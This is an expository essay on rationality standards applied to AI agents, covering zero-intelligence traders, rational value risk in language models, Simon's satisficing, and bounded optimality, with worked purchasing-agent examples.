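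The auction makes such poor matches unlikely. Only the highest bid and the lowest offer count at any moment, and a buyer who can bid up to 10 will usually outbid one who has to stop at 2. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers therefore tend to trade first, even though they name prices at random.

But the auction needed the no-loss limit too, and critics deny that the limit belongs to the market's rules. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a market's rules can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but those enforcing the rules don't know what the goods are worth to each buyer and have no reason to prevent overpaying. They regard the limit as individual rationality, the condition that the weakest models violated in Liang and Xu's negotiations. Tubaro likewise concludes that the traders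 have more than zero intelligence, since they accept only trades that leave them better off. Sunder grants that traders need the judgement to avoid losses, but considers this requirement so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the market's rules on settling accounts.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's claim that prices converge. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that formed simple beliefs from earlier bids and offers. The random traders therefore do well on efficiency but badly on price stability.

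Allocative efficiency measures the success of the market as a whole, which may differ from the success of an individual trader. Suppose a buyer values a unit at 10 and the seller's cost is 1. The trade adds 9 to the total gain whether the price is 2 or 9, but the buyer gains 8 in the first case and only 1 in the second. A company that sent a random bidder to this market could miss most of its potential profit even if the market was 99% efficient.

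The auction and the limit on traders both contributed to the result. The manufacturer can apply the same lesson by comparing its agent with one that chooses at random under the same controls. If its software rejects suppliers that need more than seven days, only B and C remain, and tossing a coin between them has an expected cost of €11,525. A language model that always picks B saves only €475 per order compared with the coin toss. It would appear to save much more compared with an agent without the seven-day rule, but most of that saving would come from the rule.

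### Rational value risk

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, apply the idea of success by a stated measure to language models. They want to distinguish a model that has learned the wrong values from one that has learned the right values but fails to give the answers that best serve them. They call the latter failure irrational reasoning, and measure it by rational value risk:

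$$\mathcal{R}(d) = \mathbb{E}[U(\text{answers from the ideal strategy})] - \mathbb{E}[U(\text{answers from } d)]$$

Here $d$ is the model's actual strategy, including settings such as its temperature, and $U$ is a utility between 0 and 1. The ideal strategy is the one with the highest expected utility. The purchasing agent's shortfall of €1,865 is the same kind of quantity, in euros.

Qian and He used six benchmarks. Three test mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and the harder MathArena), one tests programming (HumanEval), and two test conversation (UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval). In mathematics and programming, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. In conversation, a language model judges each answer against a preferred answer from the dataset. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

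Qian and He tested open-weight models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Tülu-3 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On MathArena, they also tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They normally sampled 64 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and averaged the answers' utilities, so that one lucky or unlucky answer would have little effect. They report four findings.

Rational value risk was positive in nearly every test and grew with difficulty. Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of 0.042 on GSM8K and 0.885 on the harder MathArena. On MathArena, the risk was 0.431 for GPT-5.5, 0.510 for GPT-5.2, and at least 0.913 for the smallest models.

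**Alignment training reduces the risk but does not remove it.** Qian and He tested Tülu-3-8B after each of three successive stages of training: on sample answers, on preferences, and with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Its risk on MATH fell from 0.724 to 0.361 and then to 0.342, but its risk on MathArena stayed at about 0.99.

**Taking a majority vote among several answers helps, while the effect of temperature depends on the model.** Increasing the number of votes from 2 to 32 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's risk on MATH from 0.451 to 0.212. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased its risk on MATH from 0.344 to 0.530, but hardly changed the risk of the other two models tested.

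Longer reasoning helps, with diminishing returns. On GSM8K, Tülu-3-8B's risk fell from 0.858 with no reasoning tokens to 0.152 with 256, but using 2,048 tokens lowered it only to 0.123. Longer reasoning helped much less on MathArena.

Voting works when the right answer is also the most common one. The purchasing agent picks A in 60% of runs, so a majority vote would usually make its decision worse. This may also be why voting helped less on MathArena, where the models were rarely right. Rational value risk leaves out the computation that voting and long reasoning use, while theories of the best program for a limited machine include it.

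Qian and He set the ideal strategy's utility at 1 in mathematics and programming, so rational value risk there is the proportion of wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's risk of 0.997 on MathArena means that it solved almost none of the problems. Most people can't solve competition mathematics either, and we wouldn't normally call them irrational for it. The formal definition compares the model with the best setting of its own weights, but the experiments compare it with a solver that gets every answer right.

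### How the judge changes the number

Conversation has no answer key, so Qian and He needed something to represent the ideal strategy. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the assumption that a stronger model is more likely to come close to rational reasoning. They then calculated the risk twice, once with each model judging its own answers and once with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as an external judge. The results on UltraFeedback differ considerably:

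| Model | Risk when it judges itself | Risk with the external judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.034 | 0.208 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.068 | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.119 | 0.221 |

Qwen2.5-7B ranks as the most rational of the four models when they judge themselves, but Qwen2.5-72B does when the external judge scores them. Qian and He suspect that models favour their own answers. But Qwen2.5-7B gave its own answers an average utility of 0.533, close to the external judge's 0.504. The scores differed far more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the stand-in for the ideal, which Qwen2.5-7B scored at 0.567 and the external judge at 0.713. Most of the change in risk therefore comes from how the judges scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

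The external judge comes from the same family of models as the stand-in, so it may be biased in the stand-in's favour. Qian and He randomised the order of the answers and collected several judgements of each, but they point out that repeated judgements cannot remove a judge's bias. No human judges checked the results.

The choice of judge also affects what kind of failure the number represents. A low score from an external judge may reflect a difference between the model's values and the judge's, the misalignment that Qian and He wanted to exclude. When a model judges itself, the gap is closer to a measure of failure by the model's own standards, and for Qwen2.5-7B it is small. The results show that the models often fall short of particular standards, but the results for conversation do not cleanly separate irrationality from misalignment.

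### Who chooses the measure?

Critics can object that, on this approach, whether an agent is rational depends on who sets the measure. If the purchasing department cares only about the invoice price, an agent that always orders from A is perfectly rational. Once the manufacturer counts stoppages, the same behaviour is the worst of the three choices.

A defender can accept this and say that "rational" is short for "rational by this measure". The two departments agree about what the agent does but disagree about what it should achieve, which is a question for the company's managers. This answer works only if someone fixes the measure in advance, since an evaluator who inferred it from the agent's behaviour could call any behaviour rational.

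Russell and Norvig recognised that the measure must also specify when to apply it. Always buying from B may save money this year but lead C to close its account with the company. If B then goes bankrupt, the factory has no fast supplier left. An evaluator will approve of the policy based on one year's costs but may not based on five years' costs.

If success is all that rationality requires, as the defender holds, there is no reason to call a toaster arational. It does very well if the measure is evenly browned bread, just as Gode and Sunder's traders did very well by allocative efficiency. A manufacturer choosing between purchasing systems may not care, but a philosopher who thinks that rational agents act for reasons will find the definition too broad.

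### Skill and luck in a single case

The other objection is that one result is not enough to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose one agent always buys from B, which is late 5% of the time, and a second agent pays the same prices but picks suppliers that are late 10% of the time. The second agent costs the manufacturer €250 more per order on average. If each agent places one order and their delays are independent, their results will be the same 86% of the time. The manufacturer would need about 220 orders from each agent before the expected difference between their average costs was twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in that difference).

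Language models make part of this problem easier. An engineer can send a model the same request a hundred times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, which is impossible with a human buyer. The manufacturer can then estimate how often the model would choose each supplier. It can combine these frequencies with the suppliers' delivery records to calculate the expected cost without waiting for hundreds of real deliveries.

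But the manufacturer learns nothing new about the suppliers by repeating the request. If the model recommends a ten-year contract with a company that has just opened, there are no delivery records, and the contract will succeed or fail only once. To judge the recommendation before then, the manufacturer has to ask whether the available evidence supported it. To judge whether the model recommended it because the evidence supported it, someone would have to look inside the model, which a measure of success was supposed to make unnecessary.

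## Simon's bounded rationality and the search for a good enough option

Herbert Simon held that a theory of rationality has to explain how people reach decisions as well as how good the decisions are. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) starts from the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows his options and their consequences, has stable preferences among the possible outcomes, and can calculate which option is best. Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make these calculations, or even could, when a choice is at all complex.

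Simon wanted to replace economic man with a decision-maker that has the information and computing power of real organisms. Some limits are part of the organism itself, such as how fast it can move and how much it can calculate. A language model also has internal limits, such as the amount of text it can take in at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 as shorthand for this proposal. A year earlier, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, he had asked how simple an organism's methods of choice could be while still producing the adaptive behaviour we observe.

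### Good enough instead of best

The main simplification in the 1955 paper is to sort results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon imagines someone selling a house who regards any price of at least $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, even though a rational seller would prefer the second. But offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so he needs to set a lowest price he will accept.

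A decision-maker can also set a separate threshold for each thing it cares about. Suppose the purchasing agent requires a price of at most €110 a box and delivery within seven days. A is too slow, C is too expensive, and B passes. The agent doesn't have to decide how many euros a day's delay is worth, so it can choose even with incomplete preferences, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms rule out.

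Looking for a good enough option can take far less computation than looking for the best one. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ continuations. A player who looks only for a move that leads to a clearly won position can ignore nearly all of them. The player picks a promising move, checks the opponent's replies, and drops the move if any reply defeats it. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each.

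He later called this way of choosing satisficing. It works as follows:

1. Set an aspiration level, the threshold that an option must meet.
2. Examine one option.
3. If it meets the aspiration level, take it and stop. Otherwise, examine another.
4. If satisfactory options prove hard to find, lower the aspiration level. If they prove easy to find, raise it for later choices.

A searcher that finds nothing satisfactory can widen its search instead of lowering its standards. The more an organism relies on widening the search, the more persistent Simon calls it.

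The order of the search matters because a satisficer takes the first satisfactory option it finds. If the purchasing agent would pay up to €125, B and C are both good enough, and it orders from whichever it examines first. The shopping models that Allouah and colleagues tested favoured particular rows of the page, as a satisficer would if it always started reading in the same place. A simple bias towards those rows would produce the same pattern, so their experiment does not show that the models satisfice.

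### A worked example

Suppose the agent scores each quote from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each request deducts 1 point from the agent's result, and a quote lapses unless the agent accepts it immediately. With an aspiration level of 80, one quote in five is good enough, so the agent needs five quotes on average. The quotes it accepts score between 80 and 100, with an average of 90. Deducting 5 points for the requests leaves an average result of 85.

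For any aspiration level $t$ between 0 and 100, the average net score is

$$N(t) = \frac{100+t}{2} - \frac{100}{100-t}$$

The first term is the average accepted quote and the second is the average cost of finding it. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(100-t)^2 = 200$, so the best aspiration level is about 85.9.

| Aspiration level | Average number of quotes | Average accepted quote | Average net score |
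|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 73 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 85 |
| 85.9 | 7.1 | 92.9 | 85.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 85 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | −0.5 |

The best level is about 85.9, which is exactly what an agent nets by using it. The two are equal because an agent should accept a quote if it is worth at least as much as carrying on, and carrying on is worth 85.9. In an appendix about the house sale, Simon derives the same condition for the best acceptance price on each day.

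Any aspiration level from 80 to 90 gives a result within a point of the best. An agent that guesses a level in this range therefore loses very little, whereas one that insists on 99 uses up its entire gain in searching.

But the best level depends on the distribution of offers. If demand for bearings rises and quotes then range only from 0 to 60, an agent that still uses 85.9 will search forever, and so will one that always insists on 80. The best level in this market is about 49, which an agent can calculate only if it knows that the market has changed. Simon points out that a seller who wants the optimal price needs virtually complete information about future offers. A seller without it can use what he calls "a more bumbling kind of rationality", starting with a high price and adjusting it as offers come in.

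Suppose, then, that the agent starts at 80 and lowers its aspiration level by 5 after every refusal. In the poor market it nets about 41 on average, compared with 49 for an agent that knows the distribution. In the original market it nets about 80.5, which is 4.5 less than if it had stayed at 80. Lowering the aspiration level gives a slightly worse result than keeping it fixed when the first guess was good, and a much better one when the guess was bad. An agent could instead estimate the distribution from the quotes it had seen, but it would need some initial assumptions about which distributions were likely, and much more calculation.

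Satisficing gives little guidance on how to set the first aspiration level. An agent that accepts a score of 10 would net only about 54 in the original market. Simon says that the method can replace optimisation if one sets the required payoff "reasonably". If an agent sets it too low, he says, easy success will raise its aspirations, but this helps only an agent that makes many similar choices and remembers the results.

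### Is a satisficer just a maximiser with costs?

Many economists accept that people have limits but see no need to give up maximisation. In 1961, George Stigler treated the search for a low price as an ordinary economic decision, in which a buyer searches until another quote would cost more than the buyer expects it to save. Kenneth Arrow later argued that a boundedly rational procedure can be fully optimal once the resources used in computation are counted. The worked example seems to support them, since the aspiration level of 85.9 is the solution to a maximisation problem that includes the cost of quotes.

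Viale and Gallagher (2026), in *Enactive Problem Solving and Chatbot Architectures*, report that most economists now equate bounded rationality with optimisation under constraints. Sent (2005), in *Simplifying Herbert Simon*, regards such uses of the term as a misrepresentation. Her examples include Thomas Sargent's work in macroeconomics and Robert Aumann's in game theory, where bounded rationality yields solutions that game theorists want but cannot get from fully rational players.

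Simon had anticipated the argument in 1955. He agreed that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if an agent knew the cost of finding more options and could weigh it against their value. But he was writing about agents that generally do not know these costs. Working out when to stop calculating also takes further calculation. Later researchers tried to avoid this regress by asking which program would do best on a given machine, so the machine does not have to find the answer itself.

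Milton Friedman defended maximisation differently. He argued that the only test of whether a theory is realistic enough is whether its predictions are good enough for the purpose. On this view, a theory can assume that a company calculates the most profitable price, even if it doesn't, as long as prices behave as if it did.

In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) replied that this would be reasonable if economists could observe only markets as a whole. "But we do have microscopes," he wrote. Researchers can watch people make decisions, second by second if necessary, so a theory that describes these decisions wrongly is wrong about something observable. Simon joked that economists who insist that businessmen maximise become satisficers when they evaluate their own theories.

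He also argued that the aggregate evidence doesn't favour maximisation. People usually buy less of a product when its price rises, as maximisation predicts. But Gary Becker, who supported the theory, had shown that many other decision rules produce the same result. For example, a company that spends a random share of a fixed budget on bearings will on average buy half as many if the price doubles. Gode and Sunder later used random traders to make a similar point about the efficiency of markets. Becker called any departure from maximising utility irrational, so by his definition Simon's boundedly rational agents are irrational even when they choose sensibly.

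The two theories can predict different behaviour from the same purchasing agent. Suppose an engineer tells the agent the distribution of quotes and the cost of requesting one, then shows it ten bad quotes in a row. A maximiser will keep its threshold at 85.9, because past quotes don't help predict the next one when the distribution is known. Simon's satisficer will lower its threshold. The engineer can repeat this test thousands of times without looking inside the model. If the agent lowers its threshold, a defender of maximisation could argue that it doubted the distribution it was given, but the engineer could check this by asking it to predict the next quote.

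Simon was right that predicting an agent's choices is different from explaining how it makes them. But he still needed something like the economists' standard to say which procedures are good. In the example, we know that 80 is a sensible aspiration level because it nets almost as much as 85.9. Simon concedes in his 1955 paper that comparing two procedures usually requires constructing a broader criterion of rationality that covers both.

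### Substantive and procedural rationality

Simon named the two standards in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. An order for bearings can therefore be substantively rational however the agent arrived at it, but we have to know something about the process to call it procedurally rational.

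Simon illustrates the difference between substantive and procedural rationality with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins and minerals. The prices and nutrient contents of the available foods determine which diet is substantively rational. Procedural rationality concerns how to find that diet and how much computing the search takes.

For some problems, the second question is the only useful one. A van that has to visit 20 suppliers and return to the factory can take more than 10¹⁸ different routes. Telling the driver to take the shortest one doesn't help unless there is a practical way to find it. For such problems, Simon says, a theory of rationality has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

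Simon describes two ways to make a hard problem manageable: simplify it until its optimum can be computed, or keep more of the detail and look for a satisfactory solution. Simon and his colleagues took the first approach when they planned a factory's production. They approximated its costs with a quadratic function, so the calculation was short and needed only the expected values of future quantities. Simon regarded this as satisficing too, because they claimed only that the best decision in the model would be a good one in the factory. The manufacturer did much the same when it reduced its choice of supplier to three prices, three risks and one cost of stopping the line.

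The two standards can lead to different judgments of the same behavior, as in a guessing game that Simon describes. People see a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols are X and 30% are O, and receive a reward for each correct prediction. Always guessing X would make them right 70% of the time, but they look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, which makes them right only 58% of the time. Their guesses are substantively irrational, but looking for a pattern is a reasonable procedure for someone who doesn't know the sequence is random.

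### When nobody can read the procedure

Simon could study procedures partly because he wrote some of them down. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, he developed the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, and the General Problem Solver, which used a method called means–ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, chose an operation that would reduce the difference, and then compared again. Viale and Gallagher call these early programs "fully transparent and predictable". A person can judge whether such a program searched sensibly by reading its rules, which is impossible with a language model.

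In *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, the computer scientist Edward Lee (2022) thinks that modern networks fall outside Simon's notion of rationality. He takes a rational process to be step-by-step reasoning by rules that one can explain, and bounded rationality to be the same process with limited resources. Nobody can point to a sequence of logical steps that led a deep neural network to classify an image as a stop sign, and Lee compares the result to intuition. One can explain the program that runs the network, but this explains its decisions no better than the interactions of protons and electrons explain a war.

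Lee's main example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. He says its code contains no reasoning about Go and mostly describes how to build and refine a huge set of numbers by making the program play against itself. He concludes that such networks are "not fundamentally algorithmic" and owe their success to interaction and feedback.

Lee illustrates the power of feedback with a car's cruise control, which opens the throttle when the car is too slow and closes it when the car is too fast. Without feedback, a computer would have to calculate 72,000 throttle settings in advance for a two-hour drive, using the hills on the route and the weight of the passengers.

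Lee is right that knowing the arithmetic of a network does not tell us why it made a decision. But Simon developed satisficing as an alternative to maximisation, so Lee is wrong to say that rationality in Simon's sense means reasoning by rules of logic to maximise utility. Simon also made room for intuition. He argued that chess masters can play many games at once, with only a few seconds for each move, because they recognise familiar patterns and recall what to do about them. He thought experienced executives probably react to business situations in the same way, "without much awareness" of their own thought processes.

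AlphaGo fits Simon's account better than Lee suggests. Its networks proposed moves and evaluated positions, but its programmers also wrote a search procedure that looked ahead along the most promising lines. Simon had described expert chess players as combining learned patterns with a highly selective search. Feedback doesn't distinguish networks from a satisficer either, because a satisficer also responds to feedback, raising or lowering its aspiration level according to what it finds.

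Calling a language model non-algorithmic is also misleading, because the model produces each token by fixed arithmetic and a random draw that an engineer can make repeatable. Lee shows that people cannot yet describe this calculation as a procedure for choosing suppliers. Such a description may exist without anyone having found it, as the work on Othello-GPT suggests for a much simpler network. Psychologists could learn how chess players searched by using Simon's microscopes because they could interpret what they saw, but developers often cannot interpret a network's numbers.

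They cannot fill this gap just by asking the model to explain itself. Lee recounts an experiment in which people chose the best of twelve pairs of stockings and justified their choice by colour or texture, though the pairs were identical. He predicts that someone will train a network to give a convincing explanation for any decision, and warns that people would then trust its decisions too much.

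Viale and Gallagher propose looking for procedures outside the head. In what they call enactive problem solving, a person acts, sees what happens and acts again, so that the action is part of the thinking. They present this as a development of Simon's theory. A purchasing agent that requests a quote, reads the reply and then negotiates does something similar, even though its weights stay fixed.

Their own AI example compares therapy chatbots: ELIZA, an early program that turned whatever the user typed into a question, and programs with explicit data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. They suggest that ELIZA may be better for patients because it has no goal of its own and lets them direct the conversation, while the other kind can keep pursuing a predetermined goal. They cite only anecdotal reports that users appreciated ELIZA, and concede that following the patient's lead may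 reinforce the disorder. Programmers wrote the rules of both kinds of program, so the comparison is little help in understanding learned procedures. The more useful idea is that a procedure can belong to a person and a tool together, or to a model and the software around it.

The manufacturer could use this idea to make part of its agent's procedure readable. Ordinary software could store the aspiration level, request quotes one at a time, have the model score each one, and stop at the first score that meets the level. An auditor could read the stopping rule and raise the level from 80 to 85, but still could not explain why the model scored a particular quote 83.

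## The best program a limited machine can run

Standard decision theory ignores the resources that thinking uses. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, pointed out this problem in 1967. In a draft quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

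A ticket might pay €10 if a certain digit of π, which nobody has computed, is a 7. Most people would value it at about €1, because there are ten possible digits and they have no reason to favour any of them. But the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, and the digit follows logically from the definition of π, so they permit only two values for the ticket, €10 and nothing. Anyone who computed the digit could make a certain profit from someone willing to buy or sell at €1.

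The theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that an agent knows everything that follows from what it already knows. A logically omniscient purchasing agent would know the shortest route round 20 suppliers as soon as it saw a map. No real agent is logically omniscient, which is also a problem for the coherence tests. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that obeying the laws of probability itself takes computation, so we cannot expect estimates made with limited computation to obey them. The laws require an agent to give logically equivalent statements equal probabilities, but it may not notice that two statements are equivalent. An evaluator who asks a language model hard enough questions will therefore always find some incoherence.

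The statistician I. J. Good proposed keeping the theory by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but gives you only partial information about it. You can then be coherently unsure about what the accomplice knows, though not about the digit itself. The Encyclopedia objects that this changes what the uncertainty is about. Good's proposal also doesn't help you decide whether to compute the digit.

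### Deciding how long to decide

Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. In 1971 he defined "type II rationality" as maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". By this standard, it is irrational to spend €50 on computing a digit to win €10.

Savage also wondered whether the theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes, but was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox. One difficulty is that deciding whether to think further also takes thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone choosing how much to save for retirement. They could pick an amount immediately or first choose a method for working it out. They could also think about how to choose the method, then about how to do that thinking, and so on without end. Some theorists treat the whole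 series as one large problem and try to prove that it has a solution. Thorstad replies that this looks less and less like a problem that a person with limited time faces.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, traced the difficulty to what Good seemed to be optimising, which was the thinking behind each individual decision. A chess program that met his standard would examine exactly those positions that led it to the best move it could find in the time available. But working out which positions to examine may be harder than choosing a move. They proposed judging the program that does the thinking by its performance in all the situations it may meet. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected score:

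$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\; U\big(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l, M), E)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs it can run, and $l$ is one of these programs. $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent may face, and $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$. $\text{Agent}(l, M)$ is the behaviour that $l$ produces when run on $M$, including any delay while it is computing. "Effects" stands for everything that happens in the environment as a result, and $U$ scores this history. $V$ is therefore the program's expected score.

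As in Russell and Norvig's definition, the score comes from outside the agent, and the program need not represent it. But Russell and Norvig's formula selects the best action, however long the agent would take to find it. A chess program could in principle find the right move by searching every continuation to the end, but Russell and Subramanian say this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so the program would lose on time under tournament rules. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of those that play legal chess will have the best expected result. The standard is therefore always achievable, even though nobody knows which program achieves it.

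A program may include a step that decides how long to think, but that step uses the machine's time and so affects the program's score. If the step is worth having, programs with it will score higher than programs without it. This also stops the regress, because the agent doesn't have to justify the step before taking it, or justify the justification.

The procedure that chooses the best actions may not be the best program if it takes too long. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that has three procedures for choosing an action. The procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the actions they choose are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline falls at random within 10 seconds, as it might for a mail-sorting machine that has to deal with each letter before the next arrives. Running only the 7-second procedure gives a 30% chance of finishing in time, for an expected score of 0.21.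 Running only the 5-second procedure gives an expected score of 0.25. Running all three in order also gives 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

The designer has to decide how long to look for a good program, so critics can object that the regress has only moved from the program to the designer. Russell and Subramanian find the best program only for simple kinds of machine. But a standard can be correct even if it is hard to meet, and designers usually have more time than the programs they design. A more serious limitation is that the best program depends on $p(E)$. A purchasing program that is best when suppliers are honest may do poorly when some of them lie, so someone has to estimate how many will.

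### Putting a price on reasoning

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) apply the same idea to people in *Resource-rational analysis*, which treats human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. A researcher starts by describing the problem that a mental ability solves and what would count as a perfect solution. The researcher then specifies which procedures the mind could use, what resources each one requires, and how much a more accurate answer is worth. The next step is to work out which procedure best balances accuracy against resource use and compare its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the account of the problem or of the mind's limits and repeats the process.

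Lieder and Griffiths argue that resource-rational models can reconcile people's impressive mental skills with their apparent irrationality. A shortcut that sometimes leads to mistakes may still be the best use of a limited mind. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that researchers sometimes move from using resource-rationality as a method to claiming that people really are resource-rational. He is right to separate the two, because if researchers adjust the assumed limits until the model fits, the fit alone does not show that people use their resources optimally.

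When a language model reasons in text before answering, one of the costs is easy to measure because operators commonly pay per token. In this invented example, 1,000 tokens cost $0.01, a wrong answer is worth nothing, and the operator chooses one of three reasoning lengths.

| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Cost | Net value if a right answer is worth $1 | Net value if it is worth $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
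| 200 | 0.80 | $0.002 | $0.798 | $79.998 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | $0.02 | $0.88 | $89.98 |
| 20,000 | 0.92 | $0.20 | $0.72 | $91.80 |

Suppose a model can use 200, 2,000 or 20,000 tokens to answer a question. Going from 200 to 2,000 tokens costs 1.8 cents and raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than 18 cents. Going to 20,000 tokens costs another 18 cents and adds 2 points, so it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than $9. The middle length is therefore best for a $1 answer, and the longest is best for a $100 answer. One of Russell and Subramanian's theorems uses the same calculation to show that, when time has a fixed price, the best program on their simple machine is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of running it.

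Now suppose half the questions are worth $1 and half are worth $100. Always using 20,000 tokens gives an average net value of $46.26. A program that recognises the value of each question and picks the best length for it averages $46.34, which is 8 cents more. Recognising the value is worth doing if it takes 1,000 tokens, which cost 1 cent, but not if it takes 10,000, which cost 10 cents. In the second case, the program would do better to use 20,000 tokens on every question, so an agent that never considers how long to think can be more rational than one that does.

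Average accuracy also doesn't show which questions benefit from longer reasoning. In the example, the model might answer the same 80% of questions correctly at every length. A program that could identify these questions at no cost would spend 200 tokens on each of them and 2,000 on each of the rest. It would still be right 90% of the time but would use only 560 tokens on average. If a correct answer is worth $1, the average net value per question would rise from $0.88 to about $0.894.

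### Do language models spend reasoning where it pays?

Suppose a model solves 2% of hard problems after 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 3% after 20,000. At 1 cent per 1,000 tokens, the longer reasoning costs another 18 cents per problem, so it is worth buying only if a right answer is worth more than $18.

How long an agent should think about a question depends on how much further thought will improve the answer, so a hard question doesn't always deserve more thought. An agent that keeps reasoning about a problem it has almost no chance of solving wastes as much computation as one that reasons at length about 2 + 3.

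Figures like these show how much extra reasoning improves accuracy, but not whether a model would stop at the right point on its own. To find out, an engineer could first measure the model's accuracy on each question at several fixed reasoning lengths, as in the table. The engineer could then let the model choose its own length, and vary the value it is told to place on a right answer. A model that uses its tokens well will reason for longer when a right answer is worth more, but only on questions where the extra tokens help. If it writes 20,000 tokens for every question, its operator often pays for reasoning that doesn't help, even if the answers are accurate.

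In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that some of this reasoning cannot help at all. Guo claims to prove that accuracy collapses beyond a critical depth of reasoning that depends only on a network's width and number of layers, and reports measured limits between 19 and 31 across twelve architectures. Training models on reasoning of optimal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. Guo also reports that systems with tools outperformed the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on software tasks, at about a third of the cost per task.

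If Guo is right, the limit constrains which programs a network can run, and the best program for a deep problem will pass it to a calculator or other software. But the claim is very strong, since it is supposed to hold for any amount of training, and it needs independent checking. The comparison with tools also used models from 2025. Even if there is a limit on useful reasoning, it would not show whether models use their tokens efficiently when they stay within it.

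A developer who wants a model to make better use of tokens could subtract their price from the reward during training. The training would then favour programs that score highly after costs, in line with bounded optimality. But the developer would have to choose one price for everybody. A model trained to keep costs low on questions worth $1 might stop too soon when a manufacturer asks it about a ten-year contract.

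### When a good method produces a bad act

Even the best program sometimes makes bad decisions. Thorstad gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and breakfast. The traveller searches until a hotel meets all these conditions, so they reject an excellent one for $100 because it is six miles away, and later book a barely adequate one for almost $150. Their method may be a sensible way to save time, but the booking looks irrational. The economist Frank Knight accepted in 1921 that the rational thing is to be irrational when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, a conclusion Thorstad finds paradoxical.

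According to Thorstad, most theorists of bounded rationality follow Simon in saying that an act is rational if it results from rational deliberation. On this view, the hotel booking is rational after all. Thorstad's counterexample is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

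Thorstad cites evidence that people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle sense that they may be wrong, since they take longer and are less confident than on versions without the trap. Letting a quick answer stand may still be a good policy, because checking every one would take too much effort. But if a good policy makes its results rational, then it is rational to answer "10 cents" and to bet on it. Thorstad thinks something has gone wrong in the answer even if the policy is good.

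Other philosophers lower the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. Thorstad objects that this would permit a house seller to turn down a higher offer that involves no extra delay, risk or trouble. The lower standard also doesn't explain why people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle usually withdraw that answer when someone shows them the mistake, instead of defending it as close enough.

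His own solution is to judge the method of search and the booking separately. Each is rational if no available alternative has a higher expected value, counting the time and effort the method takes. A rational method can therefore lead to an irrational booking without contradiction. He adds that the method usually deserves at least as much attention as the act. His example is a mother who borrows too much because she is occupied with feeding her children and keeping the electricity on. Taking out the loan was irrational, but she used her limited attention as well as she could.

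Thorstad answers the regress in a similar way. A person faces several separate problems, such as what to do, how to decide, and perhaps how to choose a way of deciding. Each can have a best answer without anyone solving all of them together. Beyond the first few levels, people usually either cannot deliberate or do best not to.

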